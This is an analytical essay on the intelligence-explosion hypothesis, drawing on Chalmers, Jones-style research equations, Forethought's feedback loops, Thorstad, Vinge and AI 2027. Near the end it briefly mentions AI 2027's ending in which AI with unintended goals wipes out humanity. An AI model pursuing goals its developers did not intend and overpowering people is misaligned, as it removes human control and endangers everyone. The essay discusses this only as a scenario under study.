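A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the ability was never there, so nothing about bottlenecks follows from the argument. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He chose these limits to keep the claim conservative, and thought the later steps might take only years. But all the premises could be true even if each step took thirty years and nobody noticed anything abrupt.

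He argues that AI will arrive because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it too. But in 2010 he said that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how engineers build the first AI, because some methods of making intelligence are hard to extend. Parents produce human-level minds, but they can't refine the process until it yields geniuses. Similarly, making a working brain simulation more exact doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning is easier to extend because a better learning algorithm produces a better system. Developers have used it to build language models and improve them over successive generations, so events since 2010 have favoured the premise that AI will lead to AI+.

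The explosion depends on the move from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers assumes that each machine can build a successor that exceeds it in intelligence by at least as much as the first AI+ exceeded its creator. If engineers, human or artificial, repeat this step often enough, they reach AI++. This relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's reasoning supports the claim that a machine can build a better machine, but not the further claim that the gains do not shrink.

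Chalmers describes several ways the thesis could fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might produce a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would still be more intelligent than its creator, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above where it began. Intelligence might also have an upper limit, or smarter systems might not be better designers. He replies that the thesis needs to hold only for one type of system and for a limited number of steps. If AI++ requires a hundredfold increase, for example, 49 steps of 10% are enough. But whether gains could stay that large for 49 generations is an engineering question that analysing the concept of intelligence cannot settle. None of the 27 people who commented on the paper for a special journal issue concentrated on this assumption, which mildly disappointed Chalmers.

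A gain of 10% also assumes a scale for intelligence, and Chalmers concedes that the argument can fail if someone changes the scale. He therefore offers a version that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It needs some ability, perhaps programming, that lets systems create other systems with more of the same ability. That ability would explode, and so would any ability that rises along with it. Skill in science might rise with skill in programming, while wisdom or the capacity for happiness might hardly change.

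### The research equation

Economists have an equation in which the size of the next gain depends on two numbers that people can at least try to measure. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces it to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, an economist who studies growth:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *L*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of a technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent *λ* accounts for duplicated work. If it is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them pursue the same ideas or get in one another's way. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it were zero, a team of constant size could keep the technology growing at a constant percentage rate indefinitely. If it is 0.5, each doubling of the technology cuts that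 team's percentage growth rate by 29%.

When the researchers are people, an industry can keep up its pace of progress only by hiring more of them. With *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.5, it needs 78% more researchers for every doubling of the technology. Better technology does not supply those extra people, so progress eventually slows.

AI researchers change this. Let *A* now stand for efficiency, the amount of research work that AI systems get out of a given amount of computing power, and let *C* be the stock of chips. If AI does all the research, the workforce is *L* = *C* × *A*, because systems that need half as much computing power can run in twice the numbers. Putting this into the equation gives

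d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *C*^*λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

With chips fixed, this is the growth equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p* again, with *p* equal to 1 + *λ* − *β*. Progress accelerates when *p* is above 1, which happens when *λ* is larger than *β*. Economists usually express the condition as a ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*, called the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent *p*. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, but elsewhere they differ.)

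In the example with *β* at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the number of researchers needed to keep the same pace by 78% and the number available by 100%, so the next doubling comes faster. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* frames the same condition as whether algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays constant.

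The equation also shows why a feedback loop need not produce an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better computer chips have long helped engineers run better tools for designing chips. But people still did most of the thinking, and faster chips did not increase the number of people.

### How fast is an explosion?

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after AI takes over the research takes 12 months, and *λ* is 0.6. The percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*), so each doubling takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the last. With *β* at 0.5, this factor is 0.93. The doublings take 12 months, 11.2 months, 10.4 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into about 15 years. With *β* at 0.3, the factor is 0.81 and the total is about 5 years. With *β* at 0.9, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, so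 progress slows.

| *β* | *r* | Second doubling | 32-fold gain | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 9.7 months | 3.4 years | 4.7 years | 5.2 years | 5.3 years |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 11.2 months | 4.4 years | 7.5 years | 11.2 years | 14.9 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 12 months | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | never |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 14.8 months | 7.9 years | 30 years | 273 years | never |

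An *r* above 1 is therefore not enough to make change abrupt. At 1.2, a thousandfold gain takes seven and a half years, compared with ten years of steady exponential growth. If efficiency then hit a physical limit, the acceleration would have brought it there only two and a half years sooner. People might not notice the acceleration early on, since they would have to tell a doubling time of 11.2 months from one of 12.

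An explosion is slower still close to the threshold. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves that any capability *I* that grows at a rate of at least *aI*^*p*, where *a* is a positive constant and *p* is above 1, must reach infinity within a time of *I*(0)^(1−*p*) ÷ (*a*(*p* − 1)). Because *p* − 1 is in the denominator, this limit grows without bound as *p* approaches 1. In the example, a *β* of 0.59 gives an *r* of 1.02, and infinity is then 145 years away. Whether *r* is just above or just below 1 therefore matters much less than the word "threshold" suggests.

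Progress can be rapid even if each doubling takes longer than the last, because the starting pace matters as much as *r*. Every time in the table is proportional to the length of the first doubling. If automation cut the first doubling from 12 months to 2, a thousandfold gain would take about five years even with *r* at 0.67, nearly as fast as with *r* at 2 and a slower start.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore model the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of efficiency as well as the returns to research. They estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress, at the current pace, into one year. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of AI systems that a given set of chips can run has been more than tripling every year, so three years of progress in one would take a company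 from 10 million digital workers to about 270 million, and they would also be more capable.

The infinities in the table come partly from the form of the equation. Ord shows that if progress is proportional to *A* log(*A*) instead of a power of *A*, it speeds up for ever but stays finite. He also shows that a loop with a minimum time for each round cannot reach infinity.

### Three loops

The argument so far assumes a fixed stock of chips, but AI could also improve the chips and build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough note from a research institute in Oxford, compares three feedback loops and estimates the odds that each alone would keep progress accelerating.

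In the software loop, AI develops better training methods, better synthetic data and better ways to use computing power. Forethought thinks *r* is around 1 for this loop, perhaps slightly higher, and puts the odds at about 50%. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over design and research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build both chip factories and the robots that construct them. Forethought puts the odds at about 65% for the chip technology loop and 80% for the chip production loop.

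The confidence about chip technology comes from the history of Moore's law. From 1971 to 2011, according to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. That is about 20 doublings of output for 4.2 doublings of input, or nearly five for one. Forethought also starts from an *r* of about 5. It lowers this to 3, assuming that thinking accounts for 60% of the inputs to hardware research. It then doubles the figure to 6, because better chips also allow developers to train more capable models, and reduces it to about 4, because the easiest improvements have already been made. Experts' warnings that current chip designs are near fundamental limits lower it further. These adjustments are very rough, especially the doubling, but *r* could be well below 4 and still exceed 1.

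The estimate for chip production relies less on historical evidence. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives an *r* of exactly 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it. The main factor that could lower *r* is that raw materials may become harder to extract, but Forethought replies that innovation has more than made up for this in the past.

The returns of the loops add up. The AI workforce is the number of chips multiplied by software efficiency, so doubling either doubles the workforce. A software loop with an *r* of 0.6 and a chip loop with an *r* of 0.7 would each slow down alone, but together they reach 1.3 and accelerate. Forethought puts the odds of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and 90% for all three loops.

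If the loops were independent, the chances that at least one would accelerate by itself would be about 83% and 97%. Forethought's figures are lower because some doubts apply to several loops at once. For instance, all three loops are weaker if more intelligence turns out not to help much with research. Forethought's overall expectation is lower still, because its figures leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

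The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest, since a programmer can change software in an afternoon but a chip factory takes years to build. 80,000 Hours describes two camps. People who stress algorithms expect an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, while those who stress chips and robots, many of them economists, expect a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. The 90% estimate applies to the gradual version. A sudden explosion would depend on the software loop, which Forethought gives an even chance of accelerating.

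The returns that *r* describes can also differ between a single organisation and the whole field. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several organisations that learn from one another, and finds that shared improvements can make the field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. A laboratory could therefore calculate an *r* below 1 from its own records while the figure for the industry is above 1.

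### When output pays for research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds these loops into a model of the whole economy. In the technological feedback loop, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better chips speed up software research. In the economic feedback loop, higher output pays for more research and computing power, which raise output again. Growth becomes super-exponential if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

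The model allows for partial automation, which the research equation above does not. In the simplest extension of that equation, AI does a share *s* of the research tasks and a constant number of people do the rest. The exponent on *A* becomes 1 + *sλ* − *β*, so acceleration requires *s* × *r* to be above 1. If AI does half the work, *r* must exceed 2, and if it does a fifth, *r* must exceed 5. This requirement would be hard for software alone to meet. In a network, the returns from many loops count towards the requirement, so acceleration is possible with AI doing a smaller share of the work.

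Whether an economy meets the condition depends on labour's share of income, how steeply returns diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks AI performs in each sector. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column explaining their work to a wider audience, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating 13% of tasks evenly across the economy would be enough to meet it. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on an explosion in growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods. In a simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, the economy reaches a finite-time singularity within six years.

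These low thresholds depend on how the model combines tasks. It uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard tool in economics, in which output is the product of the amounts of all the tasks, each raised to the power of its weight. Suppose labour is the only input and automated tasks have a weight of 13%. If AI does a thousand times as much of the automated work, output rises about 2.5-fold. Another thousandfold increase multiplies output by 2.5 again, and this can continue without limit even if the people doing the other 87% never work any faster. The function therefore assumes that more automated work can always make up for a fixed amount of human work. In a hospital, for example, enough automated paperwork would let the same surgeons treat any number of patients.

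Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that they assumed away such bottlenecks in these calculations, though they consider them important. When slow human tasks limit output, extra AI labour adds less and less, and growth trails off unless AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. They also warn that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to diverge, and describe their result as "a statement about possibility". One of them, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute but did this research at the University of Virginia.

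The condition is the paper's most useful contribution because it replaces a yes-or-no argument about Good's explosion with quantities that economists can estimate. The six-year figure applies to an economy with no obstacles.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, concentrates on the growth assumptions. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He rejects the claim that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond that of people.

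Thorstad stresses how much growth a thousandfold gain in intelligence requires. If intelligence rose by 2% a year, the gain would take almost 350 years, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20. Most believers therefore assume faster growth. In a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold gain just before month 18 and reaches infinity in month 18. Thorstad argues that such claims start out improbable, so they need very strong evidence, and that showing that nothing rules them out is not enough.

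He then gives evidence against them. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the easiest fish are caught first. The number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by adding large amounts of labour and money, while the productivity of their research fell 18-fold. Thorstad sees no reason to expect AI research to be an exception.

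Forethought bases its optimism on the same chip figures. Research effort rose about 18-fold while chips improved at a roughly constant percentage rate, so each unit of effort came to yield an eighteenth as much growth. Over the same period, each doubling of effort went with nearly five doublings of computing power. Falling research productivity shows that *β* is above zero, which every version of the standard model already assumes. Acceleration depends on whether *β* is below *λ*. The Moore's law example therefore does not support Thorstad's conclusion. His other two examples may support it, because the returns to AI research could turn out to be more like those in drugs than those in chips.

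The burden of proof is harder to assign than Thorstad suggests. In the research equation, steady exponential growth requires *λ* and *β* to be exactly equal once AI does the work, so some acceleration is no stranger than some slowdown. World growth also accelerated for thousands of years while extra output led to more people. These points make a period of acceleration fairly ordinary, but they give much less reason to expect a sustained one. Thorstad makes this point with von Foerster's population formula, which described a real acceleration that later stopped.

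Defenders can also make a weaker claim. The forum post *rebooting the singularity*, which introduces a paper written with Tom Davidson, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from the strong one. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and that the objections to it are less compelling. This seems right. If efficiency rose a thousandfold in five years and then stopped, Thorstad's hypothesis would be false, but a company could run a thousand times as many AI researchers as before on the same chips.

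A reader of that post disputed the assumption that doubling the number of copies of an AI doubles the research workforce. The reader argued that human researchers bring different training and ideas, while copies share the same blind spots. The reply described a hypothetical machine that could duplicate a talented researcher called Ava. Her copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that kept hiring would have to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The reader accepted this for a few Avas but thought a company staffed entirely by them would suffer from groupthink.

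The disagreement greatly affects the model's results. If doubling the number of copies added only 74% to the effective workforce, *r* in the worked example would fall from 1.2 to 0.96, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up.

Thorstad's objection about intelligence itself is stronger. Bostrom inferred from the trend in computing that machine intelligence doubles about every 18 months. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad replies that fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing returns in intelligence. Doubling every two years for half a century gives a factor of about 33 million, and he asks in what sense machines could have become 33 million times as intelligent.

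The research equation avoids this problem only because *A* measures efficiency. Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in the intelligence of each AI. He regards this as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. But extra labour may not substitute for ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that if it did, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

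The step from a vast workforce to minds as far above people as people are above mice still requires something like Chalmers's proportionality thesis. The recent growth models do not provide that thesis, and Ord calls the modelling of an actual intelligence explosion an important gap.

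## The claim that the outcome cannot be foreseen

Vinge's claim that the future is unfathomable is mostly about minds that differ from ours in kind. A company with a thousand times as many AI researchers would move very fast, but people with enough time might still follow what it was doing. In his 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind running at very high speed. "Strong superhumanity" would take more than speed, since a dog's mind would probably never reach a human insight however fast it ran.

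Vinge, who had published a story about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, met this problem when he tried to write about a human raised to superhuman intelligence. The LessWrong article *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of the reply from the magazine editor John Campbell: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can describe such a character's machines, but would have to be as clever as the character to work out its decisions.

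The 1993 essay applies this to history. Animals adapt to most problems no faster than natural selection allows. People can simulate possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would be as different from us as we are from other animals. Our models of society describe what people do, so they "must be discarded" once such minds steer events. Vinge expected even basic ideas to fail. For example, our ideas of good and evil depend on minds being separate, lasting and slow to communicate, whereas these minds might copy and merge parts of themselves.

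The claim that the outcome cannot be foreseen does not depend on the speed of change. In the notes for a 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose beginning and end people might dispute, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. In both cases, what comes afterwards is "intrinsically less knowable". But speed affects how much the claim matters. In a 1998 post, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson observed that most people accept that the world could change beyond imagining over a billion years. Vinge's radical suggestion was that so much change would probably take just a few years once superhuman AI existed.

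### Watching a stronger player

"Unfathomable" can mean that nobody can predict the details of what superhuman minds will do, that nobody can predict even the broad outcome, or that people could not understand the outcome if they saw it.

Details easily become unpredictable. A weaker player can't predict a stronger one's moves unless the game is so simple that both know the best play, as in noughts and crosses. But an operation isn't unfathomable just because the patient can't predict what the surgeon will do next.

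A weak chess player can still predict that a much stronger opponent will win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explains that he can't guess Garry Kasparov's moves but expects Kasparov to win, because he knows that Kasparov wants to win and is good at it. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the turns but can be confident of arriving.

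*Vingean uncertainty* shows with an example that these are different kinds of knowledge. Suppose you write down, for every position, how likely the chess computer Deep Blue is to make each legal move. Somebody then builds RandomBlue, a program that picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecasts of the next move are the same for both programs, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and do much better against RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a strong one you missed if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

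The broad outcome becomes unpredictable when the forecaster doesn't know what the stronger mind wants. The chess example obscures this difficulty because everyone knows that the players are trying to win. A passenger who doesn't know the driver's destination can't predict the turns or where the car will end up. Similarly, knowing that a superhuman AI will achieve its goals is little help if you don't know what those goals are. A novice also can't predict the winner when two equally strong grandmasters play, and a world with several competing AIs might be like that. The real world is also less confined than a chessboard, because nobody has a list of the possible moves in politics or engineering. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do in the game, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board.

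The outcome would be beyond understanding only if human comprehension had a limit. Chess offers little evidence of such a limit, because a novice who could never have found a grandmaster's move can often see its point once someone explains it. Vinge preferred to compare people to goldfish, which can't grasp what humans are doing however long they watch.

Hanson challenged the comparison in a debate he organised, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all. People can, so they should be able to understand a more capable mind at least in outline. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he found Hanson's view increasingly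 plausible. He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, and would draw on extraordinarily good intuition.

He was more confident in a weaker claim, that progress in a superhuman world would differ in kind from past progress and be less knowable. This is easy to believe, but it doesn't establish the premise that present models fail altogether, because a forecaster could accept it and widen the margins of error.

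### Limits that apply to any mind

Bostrom, another of the thirteen, objected that unpredictability is a much stronger claim than it sounds, because it means we can know nothing about the world after the singularity, not just little. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to work towards a good outcome, since they couldn't tell what their actions would lead to.

He thought some predictions were fairly safe. A superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences competed, economic reasoning would explain some of their behaviour. People will build the first superintelligences and can influence their values, so a forecaster who knew the builders' values would know roughly where the world was heading.

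The physicist Michael Nielsen added that the laws of physics rule some things out for everybody, such as sending signals faster than light. Almost any large project also needs energy and materials, whatever its goal. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of an alien machine full of superconducting cables. Its finders could work out that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for.

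Vinge accepted that some goals would remain out of reach for any mind, but warned that some barriers we think permanent may be our own misconceptions. A better defence of the claim that the outcome cannot be foreseen is that these limits allow very different outcomes. A rainforest and a car park obey the same laws of thermodynamics, and an AI that needs energy might or might not leave any for people. Bostrom conceded that someone who knew which values would prevail might still be unable to work out what kind of world would serve them best, or to imagine living in it. His forecast from the builders' values also assumes that builders can reliably give a machine the values they intend, so it fails when they can't, and those are the cases people have most reason to worry about.

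### Earlier horizons

During two weeks of open discussion on a mailing list, one contributor noted in a post headed *Re: The Singularity* that people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898, and people in 1898 couldn't predict 1998. If prediction normally fails over a century, that failure is not specific to AI. Another post under that heading asked for an argument that prediction becomes especially hard at some particular time, rather than just being hard in general.

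In a message headed *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) argued that the minds themselves would change. Human minds had been flexible enough to cope with earlier changes, he wrote, but this one would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a person. A farmer transported from 1798 to 1898 could have learned to catch a train. This distinction is real, but it supports the claim about understanding more than the claim about prediction, because industrial society was unpredictable in 1798 even though human minds built it.

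People might also become able to foresee more as they approached the singularity. Michael Lorrey, quoted by den Otter (1998) in a reply on the list, argued that it would always lie in the future, because people's own intelligence would grow along the way. Vinge accepted much of this. In a 2008 interview quoted in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said that his claim might be moot if people became smarter too. He recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had told him in 1982, "I intend to ride that curve". This is reassuring only for people whose own intelligence would grow in this way.

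In a post headed *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) argued that if the singularity is the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, then whether it occurs depends on who is predicting. It would not occur for anyone who could say something useful about the future, even if change had become immensely fast and machines were rapidly improving one another.

### Promises, warnings and tests

If the future is unknowable, forecasts of doom are as unfounded as promises like Kurzweil's. Vinge did not always treat the future as unknowable. His 1993 essay begins by stating that the human era will end, and it goes on to discuss extinction and immortality. In a September 1998 message headed *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) ranked the possibilities. He put a very hard takeoff first, arising from large networks of small computing devices, and no singularity at all second, because people would fail to manage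 the complexity of their software.

He admitted that he had no business speculating. But when Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" stopped clever people from thinking about the subject, he replied that in a soft takeoff such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". That answer works for someone who holds the mild claim, since a person can rank outcomes while being very unsure of them. Someone who holds the strong claim can say that extinction is possible, but has no grounds for calling it likely or unlikely.

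The strong claim is also impossible to test, because it is compatible with paradise, extinction and a world much like today's. The tests Vinge offered concern a different claim, that superhuman minds will arrive. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if they came before 2005 or after 2030. In 1998 he said that if they failed to arrive, large software projects would keep collapsing and the effectiveness of software would rise only with the logarithm of hardware power. Going from a thousand units of computing power to a million would then only double software's effectiveness.

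Vinge predicted that a sign of success in creating superhuman AI would be developers turning from conventional engineering to methods closer to biology, and that within ten or fifteen years people would describe the most powerful systems in biological terms. This was perceptive, since developers now train language models on examples instead of writing out their rules, and often can't say in advance how a model will behave. It shows that Vinge could foresee some of the development leading to superhuman AI, but it doesn't show whether anyone can foresee what happens after superhuman AI arrives. A sudden drop in the accuracy of forecasts once machines began to make the important decisions would be evidence of a barrier to foresight at that point.

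### *AI 2027*

The best-known attempt to describe in detail how such change might unfold is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. Its stated goal was "predictive accuracy", and it gave numbers that others could check. In the story, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

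In February 2026, the AI Futures Project assessed its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story, so a year's worth of predicted events was taking about eighteen months. Overestimating progress was unusual. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that most people who put numbers on AI progress in this period expected too little.

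| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Revenue of the leading AI companies | Ahead of the story |
| Their market value | At 44% of the predicted pace in early 2026, about on trend some months later |
| A score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software | Slower progress than predicted |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Behind the story |

One of the authors gave the updated figures for revenue and market value in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts. According to AI Futures Project, research speed fell short partly because the authors had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. They made that estimate before an experiment by the evaluation group METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By late 2025 the speed-up had reached roughly the level they had assumed for the start of the year.

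Most of the story's qualitative predictions were on schedule. For 2025 it described AI agents that were clumsy as personal assistants but were starting to change programming. When the scenario appeared, the forecasters at FutureSearch found it far-fetched and expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to delay the events it described. A year later they wrote that many of its specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality. Their assessment is stronger evidence than the authors' own, although "close" is a loose standard.

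Forecasters have found it harder to say who would control the technology. In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged American laboratories to lock down their secrets, assuming this could preserve a decisive lead. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* finds that capable AI spread instead. The Chinese company DeepSeek made original technical advances, models that anyone can download came within months of the best, and prices collapsed.

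These results count against the idea that the future of AI is already unpredictable. They don't test Vinge's claim, because people were still making the important decisions in 2026. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project, sorts the predictions into six categories, and everything in the story about superhuman minds belongs in the one called "Not Yet Testable".

The story also splits into two endings at about the point where Vinge would expect it to, once AI systems have become better researchers than people. The endings follow from roughly the same premises. In one, AI wipes out humanity. In the other, the developers slow down, build systems they can trust and keep control. Both endings have very capable machines, but they differ in whether those machines have the goals their developers intended.

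## What growth economics says about an explosion

In both endings of *AI 2027*, automated research soon leads to an economy of robots that grows faster than any country ever has. Economists are divided over that step, with published calculations ranging from an extra 0.07% of productivity growth a year to incomes that become infinite before 2060. Yet both sides use very similar equations, and in nearly all of them growth explodes once machines can do every task in the economy, including research. They disagree about how long it takes to get from machines that do many tasks to machines that do all of them, and how much output rises in the meantime.

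### Weak links

Kremer published his theory of population and ideas in 1993, and that year he also published a model of production inspired by the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals, or O-rings, in one of its booster rockets. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. Economists now use the term "weak links" for tasks that stay slow or scarce and so limit total output, however cheap other tasks become.

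How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is zero, no amount of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If σ is between 0 and 1, some substitution is possible, but the scarce input still sets an upper limit on output. If σ is 1 or more, increasing one input enough can raise output without limit.

Suppose an economy has many equally important tasks, people do one unit of each, and σ is 0.5. Output is then 1 divided by the average of 1 ÷ (the amount done) across all tasks. If machines make half the tasks free and unlimited, those tasks add nothing to the average, which falls from 1 to 0.5, so output only doubles. If 90% of tasks become free and unlimited, the average falls to 0.1 and output rises tenfold.

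This assumes that the displaced workers do nothing. If they all move to the remaining 10% of tasks, each of those tasks has ten times as many workers, so the average falls to 0.01 and output rises a hundredfold. In general, if a share *f* of tasks becomes free and the displaced workers stay idle, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *f*))^(σ/(1−σ)). If they move, the exponent is 1/(1 − σ), as in the formula Jones presented at the Hoover Institution (2025).

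| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, workers idle | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers idle | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 4× | 1.3× | 2.7× |
| 90% | 10× | 100× | 2.7× | 27× |
| 99% | 100× | 10,000× | 7.2× | 720× |

Most of the gain in output comes from automating the last tasks. With σ at 0.5 and workers free to move, automating the first half of the tasks multiplies output by four, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by a hundred. An economy could therefore automate most of its work without much visible effect and still see output rise enormously as it automates the rest.

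Jones's favourite example is software, which accounts for about 2% of American output. If AI made the tasks that software performs infinitely productive, output would rise by about 2% with σ at 0.5, and by less than 1% with σ at 0.3. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, a 2026 post on the blog Conversable Economist, reports a similar calculation in which replacing all cognitive labour would raise output by 19%. The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay on AI wrote the post.

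These figures are correct under the calculation's assumptions, but they leave out two things. First, displaced workers can move to other work. In an economy where labour is the only input and σ is 0.3, making a third of the work free raises output by 19% if the displaced workers stay idle and by 78% if they move. Second, software can take on new tasks. An AI that can write any program might produce software that keeps accounts, drives lorries or designs drugs, and the 2% share does not include the value of that work.

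### What past automation implies

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), is the most detailed attempt to estimate how fast weak links disappear. It begins with history, using a model in which either people or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to a machine when it becomes as cheap as the worker. The switch brings no immediate gain, because the two cost the same at that point. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving while people hardly improve at all.

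They estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines have improved at the tasks they perform at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. At that rate, a machine's productivity doubles relative to a worker's in about 19 years. They also calculate that if firms had kept adopting better machines after 1950 but had never given them new tasks, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. On this account, better machines would have added little to growth without new tasks to perform.

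The calculation depends on how many tasks firms had automated in each decade, which no statistical agency measures. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated at various dates. In private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. They call this measurement "heroic", and the results depend heavily on it. When they halved the automation rate, the minimum advantage of machines fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

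Their model of the future adds a feedback loop. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research, but ideas also get harder to find. They measure the strength of the whole loop with a number, Φ, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Φ plays a similar role to *r* in the research equation.

They simulate two scenarios. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of automation in private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. The table's figures come from slides Jones presented in May 2026 and are newer than those in the March draft. "Trend" means steady growth of 2% a year.

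| Year | Growth, historical pattern | Income, historical pattern | Growth, computer pattern | Income, computer pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2.3% | 1.04 × trend | 13% | 3.2 × trend |
| 2060 | 2.6% | 1.15 × trend | infinite | infinite |
| 2080 | 3.0% | 1.38 × trend | no value | no value |

The historical scenario has changed only a little between drafts. In January, Jones and Tonetti projected income 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060, and in March they lowered these figures to 3% and 13%. For 2080, Jones's February slides showed growth of 3.1% and income at 1.55 times trend, compared with 3.0% and 1.38 times in May. In the computer scenario, projected growth for 2040 rose over the spring from just under 10% to 13%.

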